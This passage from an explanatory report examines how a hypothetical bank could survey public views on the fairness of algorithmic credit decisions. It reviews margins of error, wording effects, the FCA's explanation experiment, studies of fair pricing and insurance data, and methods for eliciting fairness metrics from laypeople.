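Suppose the bank tests two versions of Sam's case on 500 people each. In one, a member of staff reviews the application before the bank refuses it. In the other, nobody does. For simplicity, the bank counts ratings of 5 or more as "fair". By that standard, 62% call the reviewed refusal fair, against 48% for the unreviewed one. The difference is 14 percentage points, and its 95% margin of error is

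1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 500) = 0.061

or about six points either way. The true difference among people like the respondents could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 20 points. Since the bank assigned the versions at random and changed nothing else, it can conclude that mentioning a review made people more likely to call the refusal fair.

These results don't show that the review changed the minds of 14% of people. It may have won over 20 in every 100 and put off six, and because nobody saw both versions, the data can't distinguish that from winning over 14 and putting off none. The results also don't show that most people reject unreviewed refusals. Although only 48% called the refusal fair without a review, that figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the true share could be just over half. Even with a review, 38% did not call the refusal fair.

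Respondents also judged the review from a one-sentence description. An employee who spent 30 seconds on each case and always agreed with the program would fit that description. The bank can't learn from the test whether reviews would correct any mistakes, or whether people who receive a refusal letter themselves would react like people reading about Sam.

The invented effect may be larger than a real one. Wang and colleagues told some of their participants that staff considered an algorithm's decisions case by case. These participants rated the algorithm only 0.09 points fairer on a seven-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some may have missed this detail in the long description they were given.

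### When an average hides two opposed groups

The same 14 points could come from groups that disagree about reviews. Suppose half the respondents to each version had been refused credit before:

| | No review | Review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused credit before | 36% | 76% | +40 |
| Never refused | 60% | 48% | −12 |
| Everyone | 48% | 62% | +14 |

People in the second group might worry that a reviewer would make exceptions for friends. With 250 people per cell, the margins of error are about eight and nine points, so neither difference is likely to be due to chance. If the bank published only the bottom row, it would report that reviews make refusals seem fairer, which is the opposite of what the second group thinks.

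The bank should choose which groups to compare before it sees the results. If it compares enough groups afterwards, some will differ by chance. It should also publish the full distribution of ratings, because an average of 4 out of 7 could mean that everyone chose 4 or that half chose 1 and half chose 7.

In a bail experiment by Lima and colleagues, the average ratings hid a difference between groups. Participants on average rated an algorithm that favoured historically disadvantaged groups about as badly as one that favoured privileged groups. But participants who were not White rated the first algorithm higher than White participants did on all four measures, and about as well as one that treated every group alike. Two-thirds of the participants across the two experiments were White, so the average mostly reflected White participants' opinions.

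In the hiring experiment, the more liberal participants were, the more they trusted and supported the algorithm that favoured disadvantaged groups. Lima and colleagues also say that conservatives found it as unfair as the discriminatory algorithm. But their detailed tests for this algorithm link politics to trust and support, not to the fairness rating, which is another reason to keep questions about trust, support and fairness separate.

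Participants disagreed partly because they had different people in mind. The descriptions deliberately named no groups. When the researchers asked which groups had historically been marginalised, 82% of participants mentioned racial minorities, 23% mentioned women or men, and 16% mentioned people on low incomes. A bank that asks about "disadvantaged applicants" should therefore either name the group or ask respondents whom they pictured.

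### The FCA's experiment on explaining credit decisions

What respondents know about a decision also affects how they judge it. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports the best evidence on this in lending, from an FCA experiment with 8,860 UK adults.

Participants imagined themselves as five different applicants for credit. For each one they saw the applicant's details, the lender's decision and an explanation of how an algorithm had contributed to it. They then accepted or challenged the decision, and earned money for correct answers. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of explanation:

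- all the data available to the algorithm, with sources and the averages for past applicants
- only the features the algorithm used, with their importance and whether each helped or hurt the application
- a combination, with the importance, effects, sources and averages of the features used
- the same combination plus the exact decision rule, in the form "if X is less than Y, accept"

Two of the five decisions were correct, and the other three were mistaken refusals. In one, the algorithm used wrong data, a debt collection account the applicant never had. In another, it relied entirely on the applicant's debt collection record and ignored an income of £180,000. In the third, it failed to consider relevant information, including an income of £280,000.

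The first column of figures shows results for people who saw all the data. The others show how many percentage points higher or lower each group scored.

| | All data | Features used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
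| Spotted failure to consider relevant features | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |
| Found the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |

Explanations that focused on the features the algorithm used made people slightly better at finding wrong data, unless the explanations included the rule. These explanations also made people much worse at noticing that the algorithm's reasoning was poor. People who saw the rule did worst overall but were the most likely to say they had enough information. At least 90% of every group recognised that the two correct decisions were correct, so the people who saw all the data weren't simply challenging everything.

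Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the algorithm's logic checked whether it had followed that logic and stopped asking whether the logic made sense. This is plausible, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it. A simpler possibility is that the result reflects what each explanation showed. The all-data explanation listed the applicant's high income next to the average and included a warning that the algorithm didn't always consider everything listed. The other explanations left the income out when the algorithm hadn't used it, although participants could still find it in the applicant's details.

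The experiment measured how well people detect errors, not what they consider fair. The researchers called a refusal "mistaken" if it didn't match their own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. Participants also judged imaginary applications under simplified lending rules. I would not use the figures to predict how often real customers will challenge a refusal.

Survey respondents judge the explanation they are given as well as the decision itself. If a bank shows people its decision rule and asks whether a refusal was fair, some may answer only whether the bank followed the rule. The bank would probably get fewer objections from people who felt well informed.

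Respondents should learn which information the program used and which relevant information it ignored. They also need to know who makes the final decision, whether an applicant can challenge it, and what the bank would do instead of using the program. If the bank shows the rule, it should include one case where the rule works well and one where it produces an odd result.

People may miss even clear information. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces the messages participants read, all of which stated that the tool "doesn't make decisions on its own". Afterwards, only 46% of the all-data group and about 34% of those who saw the rule correctly identified the algorithm's role, which was to flag risky applications for staff to review. The bank's test of human review would fail if most respondents didn't notice whether a review had taken place.

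The researchers calculated in the annex that they needed 2,215 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. With 500 people per version, the bank would have a similar chance only if the true difference were about nine points, so finding no significant difference would not show that reviews don't matter.

### Wording, self-interest and the day of the survey

Langer and colleagues tested how much the term a survey uses for a system affects people's answers. In their first study, 397 people gave their impressions of one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "computer program". In the second, 622 people read about a decision at work that was identical except for the term used for the decision-maker. The choice of term affected how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it. The bank's results for a "computer program"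 may therefore not be comparable with another lender's results for "AI".

Larger changes in wording can have much larger effects. In a March 2026 survey about immigration, public spending and transgender rights, the polling newsletter Strength In Numbers found that answers differed by up to 60 points between versions of the same broad question. The versions described somewhat different policies, which respondents could reasonably judge differently, and this may explain some of the gap.

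People also rate a system as fairer when it favours them. Wang and colleagues recruited 590 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed the answers of the 579 who passed an attention check. They described an algorithm that would supposedly decide who got a qualification giving access to better-paid work. The researchers then told each participant at random that they had passed or failed. Those told they had failed rated the algorithm 1.04 points less fair on the seven-point scale than those told they had passed.

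The researchers also varied the algorithm's error rates. Some participants saw nearly equal rates across groups, while others saw, for example, errors for 10.7% of women and 2.6% of men. The unequal rates lowered the fairness score by about 0.4 points. A personal failure therefore lowered it about two and a half times as much as evidence of bias against groups did.

The mix of respondents therefore matters. If the bank's applicants reacted in the same way, a sample in which 90% had received loans would rate the model about 0.4 points higher than one in which half had (1.04 × 0.4 ≈ 0.4), a difference as large as the effect of the unequal error rates. The bank should report accepted and refused applicants separately and, if it can, ask some people before they know the result. It shouldn't dismiss refused applicants as biased, since approved applicants have a stake too.

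Finally, the same person may answer the same question differently on another day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, answers to easy cases were at least 99% stable. In the three controversial cases, people departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time.

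Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. Their answers were also less stable when the two patients came out nearly equal on the factors they cared about. Many questions about fairness in lending are probably close calls of this kind. The study was small, though, and 30 of the 82 people recruited answered too few questions to be included.

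Jenke and King (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger study, *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents changed their answer when asked the same two-option question again. In four experiments, improving the wording of established survey questions made no significant difference to stability. They conclude that much of the instability comes from randomness in how people make decisions, even when they have real preferences.

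### Checking the questions before relying on the answers

The bank can catch many problems with a small pretest. It could ask ten or so people from the groups it wants to survey to read each question aloud, explain it in their own words and describe how they chose an answer. If several assume that Sam has missed payments before, the vignette needs to mention Sam's payment record. A second, larger pretest can show whether nearly everyone gives the same answer, which would make differences hard to measure.

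Comprehension questions then check whether people understood the case. For Sam's refusal, one might be "Did a member of staff look at the application?" Wang and colleagues let participants reread the description after a wrong answer but required them to answer every question correctly before continuing. This is usually better than removing people who fail. In a lending survey, the people who struggle with the text may also be the ones who struggle with refusal letters. Langer and colleagues excluded 100 of the 722 people in their second study for failing an attention check or not recalling the term they had read. If the bank does exclude anyone, it should publish the results with and without them.

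The bank can check the effect of wording by randomly showing half the respondents "computer program" and the other half "AI". It can also check the effect of answer order by reversing it for a random half. If a review has a similar effect under both terms, the bank can be more confident in that result. If not, it should report both results rather than choose the more convenient one.

Repeating a question measures how stable people's answers are. The bank could show the same conjoint pair again after a few others, or contact some respondents two weeks later. An immediate repeat is easy to add, and Jenke and King report that none of the 9,472 people in an earlier set of surveys mentioned noticing one. A later repeat shows whether opinions last, but some people won't reply, and others may have had good reason to change their minds because of events in between.

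The bank can also use repeated answers to estimate how much instability has distorted its results. In Clayton and colleagues' conjoint surveys, people made the same choice again only about 75% of the time. Suppose everyone has a settled preference but reports the opposite with probability e, independently each time. Two answers then match with probability

(1 − e)² + e²

which equals 0.75 when e is about 0.146, close to the rate in the kidney study. Errors like these pull percentages towards 50% and shrink the difference between groups to 1 − 2e, or about 71%, of its true size. If the vignette answers were equally unstable, the 14-point effect of a review would really be 14 / 0.71, or about 20 points.

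Answers to a simple vignette are probably more stable than that, since Clayton and colleagues found notably worse errors in conjoint questions than in traditional ones. The bank should use its own repeat rate and also publish the uncorrected figure. The correction assumes that everyone has a settled preference, but some applicants may be torn about whether a bank should use their postcode, and their changing answers accurately reflect that.

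## What customers of lenders, insurers and retailers call fair

Before paying for its own survey, the bank can look at research on other companies' customers. This research suggests which practices people are likely to reject and why, and how much their answers vary with the wording, the product and the country. It can't establish whether the bank's own applicants would accept the use of postcodes.

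### Snow shovels and reference prices

*Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986), the best-known research on fair prices, used short telephone interviews with randomly selected adults in Toronto and Vancouver between May 1984 and July 1985. The interviewers read out invented cases about shops, landlords and employers. In one, a hardware store that normally charges $15 for a snow shovel raises the price to $20 after a night of heavy snow. People could rate each action as completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. The table combines the last two answers.

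| What the firm does | Called it unfair | People asked |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the price of snow shovels after a storm | 82% | 107 |
| Passes on a 30-cent rise in the wholesale price of lettuce | 21% | 101 |
| Charges $200 above list price for a car during a shortage | 71% | 130 |
| Ends a $200 discount on a car during a shortage | 42% | 123 |
| Keeps its price the same when its tables become $20 cheaper to make | 47% | 100 |
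| Adds an extra $40 a month to the rent because the tenant's new job is nearby, so he is unlikely to move | 91% | 157 |

Kahneman and colleagues explain these answers with a principle they call dual entitlement. Customers feel entitled to a reference price, usually what they paid last time or the going rate, and accept that the firm is entitled to a reference profit. A firm may therefore raise its price to protect its usual profit, as the grocer did, but not to take advantage of a snowstorm. The principle applies differently when costs fall, as about half of the respondents let the table maker keep the whole saving.

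The two car cases cost the buyer the same $200, but people objected much more to a price above the list price than to the loss of a discount. A lender might likewise anger customers less by ending an introductory rate than by adding a fee. The rent case is the closest to modern personalised pricing, since the landlord uses what he knows about one tenant to charge that tenant more. A lender would do something similar if it raised the rate for applicants who its model predicted could not borrow elsewhere.

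A reference price is the price people are used to, which is not necessarily a just one. Kahneman and colleagues point out that terms people first consider unfair can become the new reference over time. A survey about a long-established practice may therefore partly measure how accustomed people are to it. The researchers used "fair" only as shorthand for what a large majority of respondents thought fair, and did not claim to show what is right.

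### What later studies confirmed

Later surveys have repeatedly found that people tolerate price rises more when costs have gone up. In *Pricing under Fairness Concerns*, Eyster, Madarász and Michaillat (2019) review supporting evidence from Switzerland, Germany, Russia, the US and the Netherlands. They also describe a 1989 study about a bank charging 25 cents to use a cash machine. Of 40 American consumers, 58% thought the charge fair if the bank's costs had risen and 29% if they had not. Those who thought it unfair were more likely to switch banks (52% against 35%), but figures from 40 people are very rough.

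The proportion of people who object has been much less consistent. *The Price of Fairness* (Buccafusco, Hemel and Talley, 2023) reports experiments with a nationally representative sample of US adults in spring 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Fewer than half called the identical rise in the price of snow shovels unfair, compared with 82% in the original study. People were more tolerant of a moderate rise if they had already considered a large one. When people were told that the extra money from a price rise would pay for workers' leave, fewer than one-fifth called it unfair. Auctions of scarce goods were still unpopular, as in 1986.

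For *Price Gouging or Market Forces?*, Snir, Levy and colleagues (2024) surveyed 904 Americans and 1,043 Israelis in late 2020 about price rises of roughly 30% on goods such as face masks and chicken. They randomly varied the reason for each rise.

| Reason given for the rise | Unacceptable to Americans | Unacceptable to Israelis |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdowns had reduced supply | 46% | 68% |
| Demand had increased | 56% | 82% |
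| No reason | 57% | 82% |

People judged an unexplained rise about as harshly as one that exploited demand, so a bank that raises its rates without comment can't expect customers to assume that its costs went up. The product also mattered, and 68% of American respondents rejected a rise in the price of toilet paper even when a supply shortage caused it. The difference between the countries is harder to interpret because the Americans were recruited through a paid online platform and the Israelis through a business news site and social media.

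Explaining the consequences of a price rise can also make people more willing to accept it. *Is the Price Right?* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2022) describes a 2021 experiment with 7,612 people in the US and Canada. Only 20.7% accepted an uncontrolled price surge when the case left out its wider economic effects. Acceptance rose to 43.5%, still a minority, when the case explained, for example, that higher prices might attract new suppliers and that a price cap would prevent this. Some of that increase probably came from describing a better result for customers. Americans and Canadians gave similar answers, so nationality is unlikely to explain the gap between the two snow-shovel results.

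A lender can therefore rely on the distinction these studies draw between cost-based and opportunistic price rises, but it shouldn't reuse their percentages.

### Why concern about AI is not a view on credit decisions

The largest recent survey in finance covers AI in general. The research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with a bank account for the FCA in April 2026, using an online panel. It set quotas for age, ethnicity, housing tenure, internet ability and other characteristics.

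Respondents rated their concern about twelve possible effects of the increased use of AI tools in financial services. Yonder counted 5, 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale as high concern. Misuse of personal or financial data came first, at 68%, followed by having no protection if something goes wrong, at 67%. A smaller share, 55%, were highly concerned that decisions about their finances would become harder to understand. The lowest figure, 42%, was for AI being biased and treating people unfairly because of their background.

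People can believe that discrimination would be very wrong and still report little concern because they think it unlikely, or unlikely to happen to them, so the survey doesn't support the conclusion that a bank's customers care little about it. An overall percentage could also hide much greater concern among the groups most exposed to discrimination, as the previous section's example of two opposed groups showed.

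AI that a customer chooses to use also differs from AI that a lender uses to judge the customer. Other questions in the survey mentioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so respondents may well have had chatbots in mind. Even the test labelled "borrowing and credit" described an assistant that examines a customer's income and debts and suggests cheaper ways to borrow. Of the people who read about it, 35% said they would use it if it only made suggestions, and 21% said they would if it could act on its own within limits they had set.

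To find out what people expect of a credit decision, a survey has to describe one, because their views on AI assistants may not match their views on lending. An applicant who would never use an AI assistant might be happy for a bank's model to check her income, and someone who likes the assistant might object to a lender using his postcode.

### Which information lenders may use

For *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat (2021) surveyed 1,095 US adults in February 2019 and weighted the responses to represent the country. Respondents read that a lender planned to use various kinds of information to predict who would fail to repay on time, and would charge those people more interest or refuse them loans. They also read that the lender had found through statistical analysis that every item helped the prediction. They then rated how fair it was to use each item, from 1 (very unfair) to 5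 (very fair). They did the same for a car insurer that wanted to predict claims. The table gives some of the average scores.

| Information | Lender | Car insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether rent is paid on time | 3.97 | Not asked |
| Credit report or score | 3.82 | 2.76 |
| Income | 3.58 | 2.37 |
| Number of addresses in five years | 2.89 | 2.45 |
| Speeding tickets | 2.75 | 3.98 |
| Zip code (the US postcode) | 2.37 | 2.58 |
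| Grocery purchases | 1.97 | 1.70 |
| Sex | 1.94 | 2.03 |
| Websites visited | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Race or ethnicity | 1.86 | 1.77 |

People's views on the use of personal data depended on the type of data and who was using it. While 68% thought it fair for a lender to use a credit score, only 36% thought so for a car insurer. For speeding tickets, more people thought it fair for the insurer than for the lender. Respondents rated a lender's use of browsing history about as badly as its use of race, which the law prohibits.

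Respondents explained some of their ratings in their own words. Those who thought an item was fair usually saw a common-sense connection, for example that someone who pays other bills on time will probably repay a loan. Fewer mentioned the statistics, although everyone had read about them. Those who thought an item was unfair often objected that it put very different people in the same category. A person may change address because of an eviction or because of a better job. One respondent wrote about insurers recording when people drive, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer."

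Opinion can split when people disagree about what an item means. For the number of past addresses, 36% considered a lender's use fair and 37% considered it unfair, so the average of 2.89 reflects divided opinion rather than widespread indifference.

The zip code score is a warning for the hypothetical bank. Its margin of error is about 0.08 points, so the average American was clearly on the unfair side of the scale. Respondents also knew that the lender found zip codes useful for prediction, and Kiviat thinks this probably made them more favourable. But they heard nothing about how zip codes would affect prices or who would be refused. Americans may also be more suspicious of zip codes than British applicants are of postcodes, because of the history of American neighbourhoods.

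### Insurers and the case for pricing by risk

British drivers seem to object to some of the same data. *Fairer insurance pricing* (2025), a report by the UK consumer group Fairer Finance, found that 54% of consumers think it unfair to charge more for car insurance because of a low credit score, and 72% object to price differences based on an email address. Most also reject the use of postcodes. But 85% think it fair to use claims for accidents that were the driver's fault, and 77% accept driving experience. The group's announcement gives neither the sample size nor the exact questions, so it is hard to know how reliable the 54% majority is.

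Insurers reply that a premium should reflect what a customer is likely to cost. The Insurance Research Council, an American body supported by insurers, describes credit history as statistically proven to predict losses. Suppose an insurer has 100 careful drivers who each cost £300 a year in claims on average, and 100 riskier drivers who each cost £700. Ignoring other expenses, it could charge everyone £500, but the careful drivers would pay £200 more than they cost. If a rival identified them and offered them cover for £350, they would leave, and the first insurer would have to charge the remaining drivers £700.

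This is a serious argument, and Fairer Finance concedes that precise pricing has lowered premiums for many people. It proposes a list of permitted factors that would bind every insurer, which would largely prevent rivals from undercutting one another in this way. Careful drivers would still pay some of the cost of insuring riskier ones. Fairer Finance prefers that to a "poverty premium", meaning higher prices for people on low incomes, who may also pay interest if they can't afford the whole premium at once.

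The two sides also disagree about what counts as risk. Fairer Finance complains that insurers often penalise people for being likely to claim rather than for their underlying risk. But an insurer pays for claims, so two equally safe drivers cost it different amounts if only one would claim for a scratched door. Customers may accept that a bad driver should pay more, but not that a poorer driver should pay more because she can't afford to repair the scratch herself.

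Pricing by risk is a kind of cost-based pricing, which the snow-shovel research suggests people should accept, but customers can't see the cost. Eyster and colleagues argue that customers who see only a higher price tend to attribute too much of it to profit. Marvin van Bekkum, one of the researchers behind a Dutch insurance survey, similarly says in a Radboud University article that the correlation may be real, but the public sees only the difference in price.

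### Control, relevance and causation

The Dutch survey offers some evidence on why people accept some factors and reject others. For *Discrimination and AI in Insurance*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025) surveyed 999 adults from an online panel. Respondents read one-sentence examples, such as an insurer setting the premium by postcode, and said how much they agreed with "I think this practice is fair". They also said whether they thought the customer could influence the premium and whether the practice seemed logical.

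Only two kinds of data, how a customer drives (as measured by a tracker in the car) and the car's maximum speed, scored above the midpoint of the five-point scale. All the others, including postcodes, scored below it.

Respondents thought a practice fairer when customers could influence the premium, but control alone didn't make a practice seem fair. They considered it unfair for an insurer to use a step counter, even though anyone who is able to walk more can raise the count. In the Insurance Research Council's survey of more than 7,000 people, most thought they could improve their credit score fairly easily. If control were decisive, credit scores should be more popular with car insurance customers than they are.

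Customers also seem to care whether a factor is relevant. When Dutch respondents saw no logic in a factor, they also considered it unfair. For example, some Dutch insurers had charged customers more if their house number included a letter, such as 10A, and few customers could guess why. However, the same people rated both logic and fairness, so some may have called a practice illogical because they already disliked it.

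People's explanations suggest that they look for causation, though none of these surveys isolates it. One of Kiviat's respondents argued that missing a credit card payment has no effect on how safely someone drives. Another accepted the use of credit history, reasoning that responsible borrowers are probably responsible drivers. They disagreed about whether the same trait affects both borrowing and driving, though neither thought that a credit score itself causes accidents. An insurer could investigate whether there is such a trait and explain what it finds.

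A factor that passes all three tests may still produce results that people reject. The Dutch respondents thought it unfair for a practice to make poorer people pay more, or for an insurer to sell a product only to a particular group. One Dutch insurer, Promovendum, markets its policies to highly educated people because they make fewer claims. Most such differences are legal, since neither education nor a house number is usually a protected feature. An insurer that only checks its factors against discrimination law will miss much of what its customers object to.

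### Personalised prices in shops and travel

Customers of retailers and travel companies easily confuse dynamic pricing with personalised pricing. Under dynamic pricing, the price rises and falls with demand, but everyone who looks at the same moment sees the same price. Personalised pricing can show two people different prices at the same moment because the seller knows different things about them.

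Personalised prices are very unpopular as a general idea. In two representative Dutch surveys of 1,233 and 1,202 people, reported in *Does everyone have a price?* (2019), an overwhelming majority called online price discrimination unfair and unacceptable. Respondents also disliked some pricing methods that companies had used for decades, so they weren't objecting only to new technology. Heidary, van der Rest and Custers (2024) asked 727 Dutch consumers about 25 specific grounds for personalising an online price, including some that are illegal. Retailers need that level of detail because student discounts and higher prices for desperate travellers are both forms of personalised pricing.

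These surveys predate the recent disputes over pricing by AI, and companies' reactions to the disputes are only indirect evidence of what customers think. The first disputes were over dynamic pricing. Elias and colleagues describe how Uber's fares in Sydney quadrupled during a hostage crisis in December 2014. After widespread condemnation, Uber apologised and offered refunds and free rides.

In July 2025, Delta Air Lines told investors that it was expanding its use of AI to set fares. Three US senators objected that this could lead to individual prices based on what each passenger would tolerate. Delta replied that it did not use personal data to set fares and had no plans to. That December, Consumer Reports and two other organisations reported that the grocery delivery service Instacart was showing shoppers different prices for the same item in the same shop. Instacart said that the differences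 were random tests that did not depend on personal data, but it ended the tests within weeks. Its customers evidently could feel cheated without being singled out, because they used another shopper's lower price as a reference price.

Since November 2025, New York has required many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The notice doesn't have to state what other people paid, so a customer can't tell from it whether she got a discount or a surcharge. The research on reference prices suggests this is what she would most want to know.

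The table brings together the main findings on each practice. The last column judges how far a company could rely on them today.

| Practice | Accepted or rejected | By whom | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising prices because demand has jumped | Rejected by 82% in Canada; opinion divided in the US | Canadians, 1984–85; Americans, 2020 | Strong that people prefer cost-based rises; weak on how many object |
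| Passing on higher costs | Accepted by 79% in Canada and a narrow majority in the US; rejected by 68% in Israel | Canadians, 1984–85; Americans and Israelis, 2020 | Strong on the general preference, but reactions depend on the product and country |
| Charging more because a customer is unlikely to leave | Rejected by 91% | 157 Canadians, 1984–85 | A clear result from one old question about rent |
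| Lenders using credit scores | Accepted by 68% | 1,095 Americans, 2019 | Good for the US; respondents read that the data predict repayment |
| Lenders using postcodes | Rejected on average | The same 1,095 Americans | Good for the US; uncertain elsewhere |
| Car insurers using accidents or at-fault claims | Accepted by about 75% in the US and 85% in the UK | Americans, 2019; UK consumers, 2025 report | Fairly strong, because two countries agree |
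| Car insurers using credit scores | Considered fair by 36% in the US and unfair by 54% in the UK | Americans, 2019; UK consumers, 2025 report | Good for the US; weaker for the UK, where the sample size is unclear |
| Car insurers tracking how people drive | Considered fair by 50% in the US; slightly favoured in the Netherlands | Americans, 2019; 999 Dutch adults, 2025 report | Moderate; Americans were sharply divided |
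| Personalising online prices | Rejected by an overwhelming majority | Two Dutch samples of about 1,200, 2019 report | Strong on the general idea in one country; weak on particular uses |
| Using AI in financial services | 42% highly concerned about bias | 5,026 UK consumers, 2026 | A large, recent survey, but not a measure of whether credit decisions are fair |

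## Asking people without AI training to set fairness criteria

A bank may know that most people object to the use of postcodes and still be unable to test whether its model treats groups fairly. To test this, it needs fairness criteria, which are testable rules such as a threshold on a metric for a named group, or a ban on using certain information. Researchers have tried three ways of getting these criteria from people without AI training: inferring a preferred metric from their choices, explaining the metrics and asking which they prefer, and helping them write their own criteria.

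### Inferring a metric from people's choices

Inferring people's fairness criteria from their judgements requires the least of participants, because they do not have to learn what terms such as equalised odds mean. Luo and colleagues' *EARN Fairness* reviews earlier studies in which laypeople picked the more discriminatory of two models, divided loan money between applicants, or labelled individual decisions as fair or unfair. The researchers then worked out which fairness metric best matched the answers.

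However, one choice can fit several metrics. The invented model in the first section approved 74 of 100 applicants in group A and 50 of 100 in group B, and the bank considered approving 74 in each group instead. A participant who prefers the original model may care about equalised odds, which the alternative violates. But the original also has smaller gaps on equal opportunity, predictive equality and the outcome test, so her choice is evidence against only one of these five metrics, demographic parity. She may not be thinking about groups at all, and may prefer the original because it lends to 7 people who would not repay, compared with at least 26 under the alternative.

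To tell these explanations apart, the bank would need many more pairs of models, each built so that the metrics disagree. Participants would also never see the rule the bank attributed to them, so they couldn't tell the bank if it had misunderstood them.

### An interface and an interview for child-maltreatment screening

In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) asked people directly about fairness metrics and recorded their reasons. They based the study on a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since 2016 to help staff decide which calls to a child abuse hotline to investigate. They interviewed four parents and eight social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, for about 90 minutes each.

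Participants thought aloud while they explored synthetic cases in an interface with three views. The first showed two cases side by side, and participants said whether the algorithm should give one of them priority. Another showed how the algorithm performed for different groups. The third arranged all the cases by their similarity to a chosen one, and participants decided what "similar" meant by giving each feature a weight. The software then calculated

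distance = √( Σ wᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² )

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two cases' values for feature i, and wᵢ is the participant's weight. If she gave the use of public assistance a weight of zero, two families that differed only in that respect would count as identical. This gives laypeople some control over a judgement that data scientists usually make for them when they apply the consistency metric.

Cheng and colleagues also asked their 12 participants whether a fair algorithm should meet three conditions for each of five characteristics, such as the child's age and the family's race. Of the 60 answers on each condition, 67% were yes for equalised odds, 43% for statistical parity (another name for demographic parity), and 42% for "unawareness", which means leaving the characteristic out of the model. Each participant gave the same answer about equalised odds for all five characteristics, so the 67%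 represents eight people.

Ten of the 12 participants wanted the algorithm to be given the child's age, often because a very young child can't describe what happened. They split evenly over whether it should be given race. Some feared that using race would lead the algorithm to reproduce racism, while others thought it needed race to correct for racism. Several people who supported equalised odds did not want to achieve it by making predictions worse for the group that currently gets better ones.

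Cheng and colleagues also found that participants had understood the yes-or-no questions in three different ways. Some took the question about statistical parity to mean "Would equal rates be enough to make the algorithm fair?" Others heard "Must a fair algorithm have equal rates?" or "Should someone force the rates to be equal?" Two people with the same opinion could therefore give opposite answers. A bank can avoid this by asking three questions:

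- If the model approved both groups at the same rate, would that be enough to make it fair?
- Could the model be fair if it approved them at different rates?
- Should the bank make the rates equal, even if the model then made more mistakes?

### EARN Fairness: explain, ask, review, negotiate

Luo and colleagues tested a four-step process called EARN (explain, ask, review and negotiate). They recruited 18 people aged 18 to 47 with no background in AI. Each spent an hour alone with a researcher, and all but one then spent an hour in a team. The participants examined a model that rated applicants as good or bad credit risks. The applicants came from the German Credit dataset, which has 1,000 records and is often used by fairness researchers.

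The researchers explained the eight metrics using software that defined each one in plain language, showed the results as bar charts, and displayed the individual applicants each bar represented. Participants could change a decision and see the effect on the metrics. Eight participants praised this feature.

The researchers then asked each participant to rank their three favourite metrics, give the thresholds they would accept and explain their reasons. Seven people put conditional statistical parity first, six counterfactual fairness and five consistency. These counts include two people who ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency equally. One person put equal opportunity first and one put equalised odds first. Nobody put demographic parity first, although two people put it third. Five people criticised it for ignoring whether applicants are creditworthy. One said, "It doesn't actually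 care about real good or bad."

Supporters of conditional statistical parity liked comparing people with others in the same kind of job or with similar savings. One participant saw the weakness described in the first section, noting that age can affect someone's employment and credit history.

The average threshold for a gap between groups was 9.28 percentage points. Luo and colleagues call this relatively strict, but it is barely below the conventional ten points, and individual answers ranged from 0 to 30. For subgroups, such as young women, the average was 13 points. Participants said they allowed more leeway because more factors were involved. A looser threshold also makes sense statistically, because the software reported the largest gap between any two subgroups, which tends to grow by chance as the number of subgroups rises.

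For the last two steps, the researchers put people with similar preferences in different teams so that each team would have something to negotiate. Each team reviewed the definitions together and then had to agree unanimously on a metric, which could be a new one. The researchers did not intervene.

Team 1 mostly followed the majority. It dropped the least popular metrics and then split three to three between counterfactual fairness and conditional statistical parity. After discussing their reasons, the members agreed to use conditional statistical parity for subgroups and keep counterfactual fairness as a second check when someone complained.

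In Team 2, everyone presented their choices and nobody changed their mind. A vote failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. One member then proposed conditional statistical parity for subgroups, followed by a metric for individuals. Five of the six members wanted counterfactual fairness as the second metric, and the sixth wanted to add consistency, so the team chose both.

Team 3, with five members present, had something closer to a debate, and two people did much of the talking. The advocate of counterfactual fairness persuaded the others to rank it first. The team ranked conditional statistical parity second and insisted that it cover at least age and gender.

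All three teams reached agreement by combining popular metrics, but they dropped some members' first choices, such as equal opportunity and equalised odds. The compromises may also have settled less than they seem to. One participant noticed during her individual session that changing people's protected features hardly altered the decisions. If the bank removed those features, the model would automatically score perfectly on counterfactual fairness as these studies measure it, and conditional statistical parity would be almost the only part of each team's compromise that still constrained the model. The bank would still have to decide which features count as legitimate grounds for comparison and how large a gap to allow. Team 1's idea of a second check after a complaint may be more useful as an appeal procedure than as a metric.

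### Letting people choose whom to protect

The EARN software measured group fairness for age, gender and foreign worker status, which the researchers had chosen in advance. In *I think this is fair*, Luo and colleagues let participants choose from all 20 features in the German data, match each feature they chose with a metric and set a threshold for each pair. They analysed the answers of 26 people, who spent nearly two hours on the study.

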